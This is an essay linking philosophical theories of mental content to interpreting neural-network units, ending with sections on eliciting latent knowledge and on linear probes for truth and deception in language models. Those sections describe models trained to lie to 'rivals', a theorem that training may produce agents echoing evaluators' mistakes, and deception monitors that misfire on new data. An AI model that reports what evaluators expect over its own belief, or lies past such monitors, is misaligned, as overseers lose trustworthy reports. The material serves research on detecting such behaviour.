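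In *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, Magnus and Cohen (2003) discuss Williamson's example of a man who knocks at your door while you hide inside. If he knows you are in, he will probably take offense when you don't answer. If he merely believes it truly, he may reconsider why he believed it, discover a mistake and leave without a grudge. Magnus and Cohen accept that knowledge has some advantage over true belief in predicting his reaction, although they doubt that it is large. But they object that a true belief *that will survive scrutiny* would predict his anger just as well as knowledge.

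Logins replies that this phrase describes either stubbornness, which is a different thing, or knowledge under another name. The dispute matters more for the theory of knowledge than for prediction. Both descriptions are useful because they combine a fact about the person's reasons with a fact about the evidence he will meet. Another critic, Jens Kipper, found that a belief that lasts all night correlates with the search even better than knowledge at the start does. That is true but of little use to a forecaster, who can't know when the burglar goes in whether his belief will last.

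Williamson openly relies on background conditions. He assumes that the truth about such matters has some tendency to come out, so well-founded beliefs usually outlast badly founded ones. If the owner has planted a convincing receipt for the sale of the diamond in the house, even a burglar with excellent information might leave before midnight.

### Fodor changes his mind

Fodor had defended narrow content partly because he thought a computational psychology needed it. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1995), he gave up narrow content and acknowledged in the preface that Burge had been closer to the truth on some of these questions. He still held that thinking is computation and that psychological laws refer to what thoughts are about. He also held that content is a matter of information. In a deliberately simple version of this idea, a thought is about dogs if dogs reliably cause thoughts of that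 kind.

The laws Fodor had in mind are commonplace. For example, people who want an omelette and believe they can't make one without breaking eggs will normally do something they intend as breaking eggs. Fodor adds that whether they succeed depends on the world around them. So even this simple law is better for predicting what people will attempt than what will result.

These commitments seem to conflict, because computation depends only on what is inside the head, while information depends on relations to things outside. Fodor compared the problem to expecting that having ears would guarantee having siblings. *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton, 1997) reconstructs his answer, which is that psychology needs only a reliable correlation between computational states and contents, rather than a guarantee. The correlation must hold in the actual world and in worlds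 with similar laws, with only infrequent, unsystematic exceptions. In the same way, looking like a dollar bill and being one go together reliably, even though forgery is possible, because the police suppress counterfeiting.

Fodor therefore had to argue that the famous counterexamples are rare. One kind involves two internal states with the same object. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and didn't want to marry his mother, although they were the same woman. Fodor replied that people usually know the facts that their success depends on, so cases like this are accidents. The other kind involves one internal state with two possible objects, as in Twin Earth. Fodor replied that the laws of nature rule out XYZ. Aydede (1997), in *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, points out that Fodor also admitted that other twin cases, such as jade, do occur, but thought it reasonable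 to treat them as accidents too.

One objection is that Fodor underestimates how persistent such cases are, since lookalikes could exist on a single planet. Aydede imagines two communities, long before modern chemistry, in separate parts of a forest with no way to travel between them. One has only H2O, and the other has only a different liquid that nobody can yet tell from it. Members of both communities would call either liquid "water" if they came across it. On Fodor's theory, content depends on what *would* cause a thought, even in circumstances that never arise. Aydede concludes that the theory gives both communities the same content, "H2O or the other liquid", and so brings back something very like narrow content.

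A description of that kind would more reliably predict what people will say in the other half of the forest. But an observer could give it only after finding out how they would respond to the other liquid. The label "horse, or cow at night" for the unit in the barn has the same drawback, since nobody would think of it before seeing how the unit responds to cows at night.

Brook and Stainton object instead that Fodor promises a mechanism that keeps content and computation together, as the police do for dollar bills, but mostly explains why none is needed. The reliability he depends on could be luck, although they suggest that natural selection might explain some of it. Blanco Salgueiro, in *Información y computación en Fodor*, also finds Fodor's treatment of cases like Oedipus unconvincing.

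The missing mechanism matters more for neural networks than for people. Training provides such a mechanism, because the training program corrects the weights after wrong answers, which tends to keep the network's outputs in line with its examples. The corrections stop when training ends, and the owner can then use the network anywhere, including in places full of things it would misclassify as horses. Fodor could reasonably say that such lookalikes are rare in ordinary human life, but nobody can say this about a network without knowing where it will be used.

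### One unit in two settings

Dennett's method requires the chess program to play well in the position now on the board. Williamson's correlation holds as long as good evidence usually leads people to true beliefs in houses like this one, and Fodor's laws hold as long as lookalikes are uncommon nearby. So each argument for the usefulness of broad descriptions depends on a link between internal states and the world that must hold where the prediction is made. Evidence that the link held in one setting is good evidence that it holds in another only to the extent that the two are alike in the ways that matter, which is in doubt after a distribution shift.

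An invented example shows how much can depend on it. A unit in a network fires on 98 percent of pictures of horses and on 2 percent of pictures of other things. Half of the training pictures show horses. An observer labels the unit "horse" and predicts that it will fire if and only if the picture shows a horse. Let p be the proportion of horses, h the proportion of horses on which the unit fires, and f the proportion of other things on which it fires. The observer's rule is then right with probability

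A = p · h + (1 − p) · (1 − f)

On the training set, the rule is right 0.50 × 0.98 + 0.50 × 0.98 of the time, or 98 percent. The owner then moves the network, with its weights unchanged, to a place where 10 percent of the pictures show horses and 90 percent show cows at night. The unit still fires on 98 percent of the horses, but it also fires on 70 percent of the cows. The rule is now right 0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.30 of the time, or about 37 percent.

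The table separates the two changes that the move involved. Its last column gives the chance that a picture shows a horse when the unit fires.

| Setting | Horses | Fires on other things | Rule is right | Horse, if the unit fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50% | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| Fewer horses, other things as in training | 10% | 2% | 98% | 84% |
| Fewer horses, the rest cows at night | 10% | 70% | 37% | 13% |

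Making horses rarer does not affect how well the observer predicts the unit, because in this example the rule is equally accurate for horses and for other things. It does make the unit's firing a less reliable sign that an animal is a horse. The observer's predictions get worse because the unit also fires on cows. Once it fires on more than about 55 percent of them, the observer would do better to toss a coin. Always predicting that the unit will fire would be right 73 percent of the time in the new setting, about twice as often as the rule based on the label.

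No one could have ruled this out from the training record. Suppose one in a hundred of the training pictures without horses showed a cow at night, and the unit fired on 70 percent of those. They would account for only 0.7 of the 2 percentage points of false alarms, so an observer who saw just the total would have no reason to suspect cows in particular. If the training set contained no such pictures, the total would not include any of the unit's responses to them.

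### Does content explain, or is it a gloss?

Philosophers of neuroscience disagree about whether scientists need content once they know what a system computes. Egan holds that the mathematical function explains the system's abilities and that content is a "gloss" scientists add to help readers connect the theory to familiar things. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends content against this view but accepts Egan's conditions for content to be part of the theory itself. Scientists must tell internal states apart partly by their content, so that a change in content would make a difference to the system. The content must also depend on a natural relation between the state and the world, not on what is convenient for communication.

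His example is a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao of cells that respond to faces in the brains of macaques. The researchers marked landmarks on 200 photographs of faces and derived 25 measurements of shape, such as a combination of hairline, face width and eye height. Another 25 measurements covered appearance, such as the texture and color of the skin. Each face thus became a list of 50 numbers, x₁ to x₅₀. Each cell also had 50 numbers, a₁ to a₅₀, which recorded how strongly it responded to each measurement. A cell's response to a face then depended on the sum

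a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₅₀x₅₀

Some cells responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance, but both kinds computed this same type of sum. Heemskerk argues that the researchers therefore distinguished the cells by content, not by mathematical function. One might object that cells with different numbers in their sums compute different functions. He replies that those numbers come from the cells' observed responses to features of faces, and that no mathematical principle determines them.

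This reply explains where the researchers got the numbers, but it doesn't show that anyone needs the word "shape" to use them. Someone with a cell's 50 numbers and a procedure for measuring a new face could predict the cell's response without mentioning content. But the procedure measures faces, so the prediction still depends on a relation between the cell and something outside the brain. Egan also keeps such relations in her theory, as facts about what internal states correlate with in normal conditions. For a forecaster, then, the two philosophers disagree less than they seem to, since both accept that a record of how a cell responds to outside things is useful and they differ over whether to call this content.

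Heemskerk also restricts content to information that later stages of the system can decode. His reason is that a researcher with good instruments can often extract more information from a cell than the rest of the brain can use. In one experiment he cites, only some of the information that researchers could read from brain activity was statistically related to what people went on to do. The restriction makes sense for prediction, because information that the system can't use won't affect its behavior. But Chang and Tsao mostly showed what they themselves could decode. They reconstructed faces accurately from about 200 cells, and hypothesized that the monkey's brain does something similar.

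Heemskerk concedes that "face" is only a gloss on these cells' content. He thinks their real content is the technical kind of shape or appearance that the researchers defined. This matters a lot for anyone who wants to predict from labels, because "face cell" is the description most people would remember, and it doesn't indicate which of two faces will produce the stronger response. The technical description does, at least for faces like those in the study. For a cartoon, or a face turned to one side, someone would first have to decide where the landmarks go and then test whether the cells still respond as the sum predicts.

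## Why does training leave it open what a feature is about?

The label "horse" fits the barn unit's record on the training pictures. "Horse, or cow at night" fits it about as well, because the pictures included almost no cows at night, and so does the colleague's description, "large animal of one even tone". The three labels lead to different forecasts for other pictures:

| Picture | In training? | "Horse" | "Horse, or cow at night" | "Large animal of one even tone" |
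|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown horse by day | Yes | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Black-and-white cow by day | Yes | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Cow at night | Almost never | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| Patchy horse by day | No | Fires | Fires | Silent |

The number of rival labels doubles with each kind of picture that the training set leaves out. Suppose it leaves out ten kinds that the network may be shown later. A rule for predicting whether the unit responds must give a yes or a no for each kind, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules agree about everything in the training set and differ only about what it omits. The network's design and the training procedure make some of these rules more likely to be learned than others, but the training record doesn't show which one the network learned. Philosophers have looked for further facts that would settle what a state is about, and some of those facts might also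 help predict how the unit will respond to new kinds of picture.

### "Horse" or "horse, or cow at night"?

The disjunction problem is named for the "or" in the longer label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) introduces it with a deliberately crude theory, on which a state represents cats if and only if cats always cause it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Because a fox caused her thought, the theory implies that thoughts of that kind are about "a cat or a small fox", so she isn't wrong. The theory would rule out every other mistake in the same way.

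Counting only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view, may not settle what a state is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives two objections that Fodor raised in 1984. First, if only dogs trigger a state in good light, the state might mean "dog" or "dog in good light". Second, even if it means "dog" in good light, it might not mean "dog" in the dark. A forecaster has a similar difficulty, because a unit's responses in normal conditions don't establish how it will respond in other conditions.

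### The horse, its image or the pixels?

A horse affects the unit only through a chain of intermediate steps. Light reflects from the horse into the camera, the sensor turns the light into numbers, and the earlier layers of the network process them. The *distance problem* is to explain why the unit should represent the horse, at the far end of this chain, rather than the image or the sensor readings.

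The philosopher Fred Dretske illustrated the problem with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria toward magnetic north, which in their part of the ocean also leads them down to mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can draw them up into water with more oxygen, where they die. In that case, the magnets have misrepresented the surroundings if they represent low oxygen, but not if they represent the direction of the local magnetic field.

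The horse unit could be about the horse, the image of a horse or the usual pixel values, which always occurred together in training. Two changes to the barn would separate them. If someone hangs a life-size poster of a horse in front of the camera, there is an image of a horse but no horse. If the owner installs a camera that swaps the red and blue values, there may be a horse but not the usual pixel values.

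A label in terms of pixel values would stay closest to what the unit receives, but a complete one would have to spell out everything the network does to compute the unit's number. A shorter label, such as "large brown patch near the center", would again be a guess about how the unit responds to untested pictures.

Landau and Keren argue that both problems affect machine-learning research that relies on correlations. They also report a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more chances for accidental correlations between activations and a property of interest. So a researcher who searches a very large network for a unit that matches "horse" may find one that matches by chance, and a chance match in one set of pictures is no reason to expect a match in another.

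### Contents from correlation

Dretske's early theory relied on a strict notion of *indication*. A state N indicates a condition F only if, given suitable background conditions, F is certain whenever N occurs:

P(F | N) = 1

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that this approach leads to a dilemma. If a state's content must have accompanied it every time during learning, the content is definite, but animals make mistakes while they learn, and few signals in nature are perfect. If a lower probability is enough, mistakes during learning become possible, but many conditions then qualify as the content.

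The horse unit has both difficulties. In the invented figures used earlier, 98 percent of its firings in training came from horses, so under the strict notion it doesn't indicate horses, only something that was present every time it fired, perhaps a pattern in the pixels. If 98 percent is enough, it indicates horses, but also "horse, or cow at night" and "large animal of one even tone".

Another problem is that Dretske's formula gives the chance that a horse is present when the unit fires, while a forecaster needs the chance that the unit will fire, both when a horse is present and when one isn't. A perfect indicator of horses never fires without a horse, but it could still fail to fire for half the horses.

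Dretske later proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. He also thought that learning could solve the distance problem. If a creature can keep discovering new signs of the same thing, there is no fixed list of images or sensations that its state could be about instead. Critics dispute whether this works. Even if it does, it wouldn't help with a network whose weights no longer change, because such a network can't learn new signs of horses.

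### Contents from selected functions

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. On the usual account, its function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping, not for thumping. *Teleological* theories use such functions to explain content. Many of their supporters think learning can create functions too. Training a network could do so by keeping the weight changes that lowered the error.

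These theories give different answers about a frog that shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Ruth Millikan starts from the mechanism that uses the frog's visual signal. That mechanism fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so on her theory the signal means that there is frog food. The mechanism's function determines what the signal is supposed to correspond to, and the signal is false when it doesn't correspond. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, emphasize that Millikan doesn't build content out of correlations.

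Karen Neander starts from what the visual system can detect. Natural selection can favor only a sensitivity that some ancestors had, and no frog's eyes were ever sensitive to nutritional value. On her theory, the signal means that something small, dark and moving is present. So a frog that snaps at a passing pellet is mistaken according to Millikan's theory but not Neander's.

Millikan's and Neander's theories also give the horse unit different contents. Later layers used the unit to produce the answer "horse", which lowered the error when the picture showed a horse. On Millikan's theory, the unit probably means "horse", so firing at the cow was a mistake. Firing at the cow was correct on Neander's theory, because there the unit means something like "large animal of one even tone".

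Paul Pietroski's story about imaginary creatures called kimu shows how such a difference matters for prediction. The kimu were color-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state means there are fewer snorf in that direction. On Neander's theory it means "red".

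Suppose someone plants a red flag in the middle of a crowd of snorf. The kimu will walk toward it. An observer who thinks the state means "red" would predict this, while one who thinks it means "fewer snorf this way" would expect the kimu to stay away from the crowd. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's answer by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. If so, that would help explain why the habit spread, but it doesn't help predict what the kimu will do about the flag.

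Neander's content did better because it describes what the creature responds to. But an observer usually has to test those responses before assigning such a content, as with the label "horse, or cow at night". Even then, the content doesn't guarantee the response. Frogs with certain brain injuries will try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs, even though on Neander's theory their signals still mean "small, dark and moving".

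### Why a mistake is hard to forecast from content

Teleological theories deliberately allow a gap between a state's content and its responses to explain error. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete any. Similarly, a state keeps its content when it responds to the wrong thing, so the same content is compatible with both right and wrong responses.

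Cappelen and Dever point out that two networks can learn slightly different things from the same pictures. Suppose one network's horse unit fires at cows at night and the other's doesn't. Both units have the same selected function, so on Millikan's theory both mean "horse". An observer who knows this can say in advance that firing at a cow would be a mistake, but can't say which network will make it.

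Buckner contrasts such attributions with claims in physics. If an electron fails to attract a positively charged particle, physicists count this as evidence against the theory that electrons have negative charge, not as a mistake by the electron. If someone applies the concept *apple* to a piece of wax fruit, we usually still take the concept to be about apples and say the person made a mistake. This is reasonable if the aim is to evaluate the person's thought. But an observer who treats a network's failures as mistakes in this way, like the researcher in the barn, can keep any label, however badly it predicts the network's behavior.

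Knowing a unit's function still helps an observer predict how it will respond to pictures like those in training. To predict its response to other pictures, the observer needs to know how the unit detected horses, which can't be determined from its function.

Two systems can also respond in the same way when only one of them has content. Donald Davidson imagined *Swampman*, an exact replica of himself that forms by chance from particles in a swamp. Like Stich's replica, it would behave as the original would. But standard teleological theories imply that it has no beliefs at all, because it has no history of selection or learning.

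Nicholas Shea's theory, *varitel semantics*, depends less on evolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shea looks for systems that produce an outcome robustly, meaning across a range of inputs and conditions. Evolution, learning or the system's own survival must also have helped to stabilize that outcome, though Shea allows a designer's purpose to serve instead. The system must contain parts that stand in a useful relation to its surroundings, such as a correlation or a similarity of structure. The contents of these parts help explain how the system succeeds at its task.

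If the farm network's task is to sort animals, its horse unit probably means "horse" on Shea's theory, because its correlation with horses explains much of the network's success. Landau and Keren think the theory suits AI systems, since it allows learning and design to create the relevant functions. Robustness is also relevant to forecasting, because a network that has sorted animals correctly in rain, snow and fog is more likely to sort them correctly at dusk than one that has done so only in sunshine. But an observer can make that forecast from the record of conditions in which the network succeeded, without deciding what any unit means.

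### Contents from future learning

Buckner proposes that the content of a representation is the property that properly functioning error-correction learning would make it track better in the system's environment, if learning changed it at all. The system must be able to detect its own errors by comparing what it expected with what it observed. For instance, a hunter's dog that mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck may expect quacking and feathers, and it can learn from their absence.

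When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger at the zoo, she called it a big kitty. He argues that her concept already meant "cat", even though she could not yet tell cats from tigers, because further experience would almost certainly teach her the difference. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets no matter how many it catches has no content of this kind.

The theory has helped produce a successful prediction in a new situation. Ravens hide food and guard it more carefully when another raven is watching. Skeptics said that the ravens might represent only where the other bird's eyes were pointing, not what it could see. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) first taught ravens to watch through a peephole as a person hid food, and then to steal it. The ravens then hid food next to an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They couldn't see another bird's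 eyes, but they guarded the food as they did when a competitor was in view.

The experimenters had expected this because they thought the ravens represented seeing. Some skeptics remain unconvinced. Still, this is better evidence that attributing content helps predict behavior than a label's fit with past behavior would be, because the experimenters chose a situation in which the two proposed contents led to different forecasts. They also had to assume that ravens could connect their own use of the peephole with another bird's.

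Whether the horse unit has forward-looking content depends on whether the network is still learning. If the network's weights are fixed, the unit has none. If the network keeps learning from labels that people supply, Buckner would hesitate to attribute such content, because people then decide what counts as an error. A clearer case is a network that learns to predict the next frame of a video. It might fire its horse unit for a dark shape, predict a brown flank at sunrise and receive an image of black and white patches instead. If learning from such errors would steadily lead the network to fire the unit only for horses, the unit already means "horse".

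We can use that content to predict that the unit will probably ignore the hundredth cow, but not to predict how it will respond to the first. Buckner accepts that his theory requires a wider view of what content should predict, including how a system responds to evidence of its mistakes. The table shows how the theories apply to the unit on its first night in the barn.

| Theory | Likely content | Firing at the cow | What the content implies about the next cow |
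|---|---|---|---|
| Strict correlation | Whatever was present at every firing in training | Correct if the cow shares it | Nothing without a test in the barn |
| Millikan | Horse | A mistake | Firing would be another mistake |
| Neander | Large animal of one even tone | Correct | It will probably fire, if the observer has identified its sensitivity correctly |
| Shea | Probably horse | A mistake | Firing would be another mistake |
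| Forward-looking, fixed weights | None of this kind | Neither | Nothing |
| Forward-looking, still learning | Horse, if learning leads there | A mistake | It will fire less often as the errors accumulate |

### An exchange about what counts as a mistake

Researchers who study the insides of AI systems have debated the same example. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (2025), a dialogue by johnswentworth and Petersen, the speakers imagine a network that cleans up noisy images. It contains an activation pattern for horses, and a picture of a cow at night sets off the pattern, so the network restores the picture as if it showed a horse. ("Interp" is short for interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside.)

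The speakers worry that researchers mostly look for a pattern that is active if and only if a horse is present. A pattern that meant "horse" but was sometimes wrong would fail this test, and a researcher might conclude that it had several unrelated meanings. They suggest looking at both what the pattern does and what training optimized it for, although johnswentworth doubts that this is necessarily the right approach.

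One commenter replied that we should judge whether the network is mistaken by its later predictions. If it predicts a brown coat when someone points a flashlight at the cow, it has made a checkable error. If it assigns equal probability to a brown coat and to black and white patches, then "horse, or cow at night" may be an accurate description of what the pattern means.

This proposal is more useful to a forecaster than an appeal to history, because it links the label to what the rest of the network does. A researcher could give the image network a very dark picture of a cow and see whether it restores a horse or a cow. But that would test only one kind of picture, and later parts of the network might behave differently with another. The test is also less informative for the farm network, which outputs only an animal's name and doesn't predict its coat.

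Another comment under *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raised a problem for defining functions by past selection. If nobody's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, evolution could not have selected against mistaking one for a horse. The commenter suggested defining the function by future selection instead, which is close to Buckner's view. Someone else pointed out that an unreliable cat detector in one layer need not make the whole model unreliable, since later layers may correct its errors. So correctly predicting a unit's response may not be enough to predict the network's final answer.

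### Eliciting latent knowledge

The disjunction problem also arises for systems that answer questions. Suppose developers train a system to say whether code is correct. An engineer checks each answer, and the training program rewards answers the engineer agrees with. If the engineer is always right during training, the system might be learning to report either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. The two aims lead to the same answers until the code contains a bug the engineer would miss.

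In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu introduced the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to train a system to report its beliefs honestly, including about matters people can't check. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the problem and proved a limit on what training by feedback can guarantee.

A variable is *latent* for someone who can't observe it directly. Neptune was latent for astronomers until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846, although they had already worked out its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. A system may infer more than its developers about a latent variable because it receives more information or because it makes better use of the same information. For example, a drone may work out the shapes of nearby objects from laser measurements that a person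 can see but not interpret.

The paper uses *causal influence diagrams*, which are graphs with arrows from causes to effects. In a simplified version of the code example, the main variables are:

- X, the piece of code;
- Y, whether the code is correct;
- D, the system's answer;
- E, the engineer's verdict;
- U, the training score, which is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise.

Both the system and the engineer see X. When the engineer can't observe Y, the score can't depend on it directly, so no arrow runs from Y to U. An increase in subtle bugs would be a distribution shift. An *agent* is a rule that assigns a policy to every possible shift, and a policy determines how the agent answers given the information it receives. The agent is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if its policy gets the highest expected score on each of them.

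An answer is *truthful* if it matches Y. It is *honest* if it is the agent's own best guess about Y. If Pr_A stands for probability according to the agent's model of the world, the answer y is honest when, for every alternative y′,

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | observations)

A soccer referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time gives an honest but false decision when they are wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honest answers and true answers are the same for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information. So rewarding true answers is a reasonable way to encourage honesty when evaluators can recognize the truth, but it becomes difficult when they can't.

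### What the theorem proves

Friedl and colleagues call an agent that gives the answer its evaluators would give an *evaluation simulator*. One of their theorems covers training in which the evaluators make mistakes that the agent can learn to predict. Suppose an engineer evaluating the agent's code approves every piece with a certain kind of bug, and 5 percent of the training examples contain it. An honest agent that spots every bug will agree with the engineer 95 percent of the time, while a simulator can agree 100 percent of the time. Under the theorem's conditions, every robustly capable agent will be a simulator.

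The impossibility theorem covers the more favorable case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. It assumes that the training strategy is *indifferent* between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions. This means that, for all the developers know, training could produce any of them. The proof has four steps:

1. Define two goals. An agent with the truth goal aims to give the most likely true answer, and an agent with the verdict goal aims to match the evaluator.
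2. On every training distribution, the evaluator is right, so the same policies are best for both goals.
3. Take an agent that pursues the verdict goal as well as possible on every distribution. By step 2, it also does as well as possible on the truth goal throughout training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it.
4. On some other distribution, the evaluator makes mistakes. There, the agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer even though its own best guess is different.

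Suppose both agents get all 1,000 training examples right. A user then gives them 100 programs with subtle bugs, 40 of which the engineer would have caught. If the honest agent can recognize all the bugs, it reports 100, while the simulator reports 40. More examples of the original kind wouldn't have distinguished the agents, because both would have given the same answers.

This differs in an important way from the dispute about the horse unit, in which both sides can agree about every response. The honest agent and the simulator give different answers to the same program, so they can't be internal duplicates. Here, training leaves open which system the developers will get, and therefore what it will do. (The same proof applies to goals other than answering questions, and researchers have seen trained agents pursue the wrong goal in new environments.)

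The theorem shows only that training may produce a simulator, not how likely that is. It doesn't apply to a training strategy that reliably favors honest agents over simulators, perhaps because of the network's design or because honesty is easier to learn. To rely on such a preference, developers would need evidence other than training scores, because the two agents score the same in training.

Better evaluation can also help. If the engineer gets a tool that reveals some of the subtle bugs, the developers can add programs with those bugs to the training set, and a simulator of the unaided engineer will lose points on them. But the theorem still applies if the engineer would misjudge other programs even with the tool.

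Friedl and colleagues simplify the problem in their model by assuming that the agent and the developers think about the world in terms of the same variables, that every question clearly refers to one of those variables, and that the agent makes no mistakes about what it observes. A real system might have no concept that matches "correct code" as an engineer understands it. It would then be unclear what counts as an honest answer, so dropping the assumption of shared variables would probably make the problem harder.

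The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the system, because it covers only training that depends on behavior alone. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future researchers use such methods to provide feedback. This offers some hope because a capable simulator would have its own best guess about a bug even while it repeated the engineer's verdict. But developers would first have to find that guess among the system's activations. If they searched for an internal variable that matched the right answers on programs the engineer had judged correctly, a variable tracking the engineer's verdict would match just as well as one tracking the truth.

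## What does a probe for truth or lying measure on new data?

Researchers have been searching language models for variables of this kind for several years, usually with a *probe*, a simple classifier fitted to a network's activations to read off some property. A dependable probe for lying might catch a false answer that looks just like an honest one. But researchers name a probe after the labels on the examples they fitted it to, so the name can mislead on new data, just as "horse detector" can.

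### How researchers fit, name and score a probe

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and at each layer it turns every token into a long list of activations x. In Llama-3.3-70B, a model that many of these experiments use, the list has 8,192 numbers. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s(x) = w · x + b

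The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score s(x) measures how far x lies along it. To choose w and b, researchers collect examples, label each one 1 or 0, and usually apply *logistic regression*, which turns each score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The model's own weights stay fixed. The fitting uses only activations and labels, so whether the result is a "truth probe" or a "deception probe" depends on what the researchers meant by the labels.

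The usual measure of success is the *AUROC*, the chance that a probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1.0, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is inverted. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one lie and one honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.83.

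A monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the threshold is well placed. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rechecked a well-known probe whose developers had reported in 2025 that it caught at least 96 percent of lies while flagging 1 percent of honest answers. After correcting a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, they found that the probe caught 73.2 percent of lies.

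Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, fitted 2,000 probes of the same general kind. They placed the same factual statement after two system prompts, which are standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other told it to pretend to be a deceptive person. They left out the last five tokens, so the probe's input included "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false. The labels therefore recorded which instruction the model had received, and no one had told a lie in the ordinary sense.

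The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in the probes' AUROC, and the choice of facts for only 2.5 percent. With the standard instructions, the probe scored 0.984 on one dataset of lies and 0.374 on another. The second dataset includes models playing roles that call for a lie. In one case, the model speaking for Boeing truthfully answered a question about software problems, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

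Natarajan and colleagues conclude that such probes detect an intention to deceive, and suggest that the standard one may react to telling the truth where a lie would be expected. But in a control experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) found that similar probes could still tell the two instructions apart when the response stated no value and so was neither true nor a lie. A probe that can do this may be detecting the instruction itself.

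### One probe with two names

Jayabahu's main experiment is a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, either 0 or 1. The person who asks for it is an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true value and tell a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, according to a code in the prompt. The letters and the code change on every trial, so no letter regularly goes with a particular value. Suppose the bit is 1, K stands for 1 and L stands for 0:

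| Label | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1 | 1 |
| The prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| The prescribed letter | K | L |
| The model's actual answer | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

Jayabahu first fitted a probe on ally trials alone, using the activations just before the model answers and labeling each trial with the true bit. On those trials the true bit always equals the prescribed answer, so labeling them with the prescribed answer would have produced exactly the same w. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. One could call the result a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe, and the ally trials give no reason to prefer either name.

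On rival trials the two names lead to opposite forecasts. To see why, take a random rival trial whose bit is 1 and another whose bit is 0, and call their scores s₁ and s₀. If ties count as half, the AUROC of the probe as a detector of truth is

P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

The prescribed answer to a rival is the opposite of the bit, so the trial whose bit is 0 is now the positive case. The AUROC of the same probe as a detector of the prescribed answer is

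P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

The sum is P(s₁ > s₀) + P(s₀ > s₁) + P(s₁ = s₀), which equals 1 because exactly one of these events must happen. A probe that scores 0.2 for truth on rival trials must score 0.8 for the prescribed answer, whatever happens inside the model.

Jayabahu then trained the model Gemma-2-9B to play the game by rewarding true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. In all three training runs, the model learned to answer falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The true bit could still be decoded from the same activations, since a probe fitted on both ally and rival trials, again labelled with the true bit, scored 1.000. Anyone who relied on the name "truth probe" might have wrongly concluded from the first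 probe's score that the model no longer represented the true bit.

"Prescribed-answer probe" would have been the better name for Gemma, but not for every model. In two other training runs, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B ended up giving rivals the same value whatever the bit was, and probes fitted on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials. When Jayabahu trained the same Llama model with a different step size and batch size, it learned to lie to rivals every time, and the probe scored 0.056. So even someone who knew the original model, the task and every ally trial could not have told which name would better predict the probe's results on rival trials.

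### Two probes that pass the same check

Developers normally test a probe on held-out examples. Jayabahu showed that this may not help, by giving Llama-3.1-8B 15 different instructions about how to treat rivals without changing the model's weights. Jayabahu fitted one probe under the first instruction and used it unchanged for the other 14, and also fitted a new probe for each of those 14.

On rival trials, the frozen probe's AUROC ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, while the new probes' ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The frozen probe's high scores suggest that the instructions had not drastically changed how the model represents the bit. Under one instruction, both probes classified every held-back ally trial correctly, but on the same set of rival trials the new probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the frozen probe's was 0.986.

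A newly fitted probe sometimes does better than a frozen one. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A frozen probe from the original game scored as low as 0.282 on this version, while a probe fitted on it reached 1.000.

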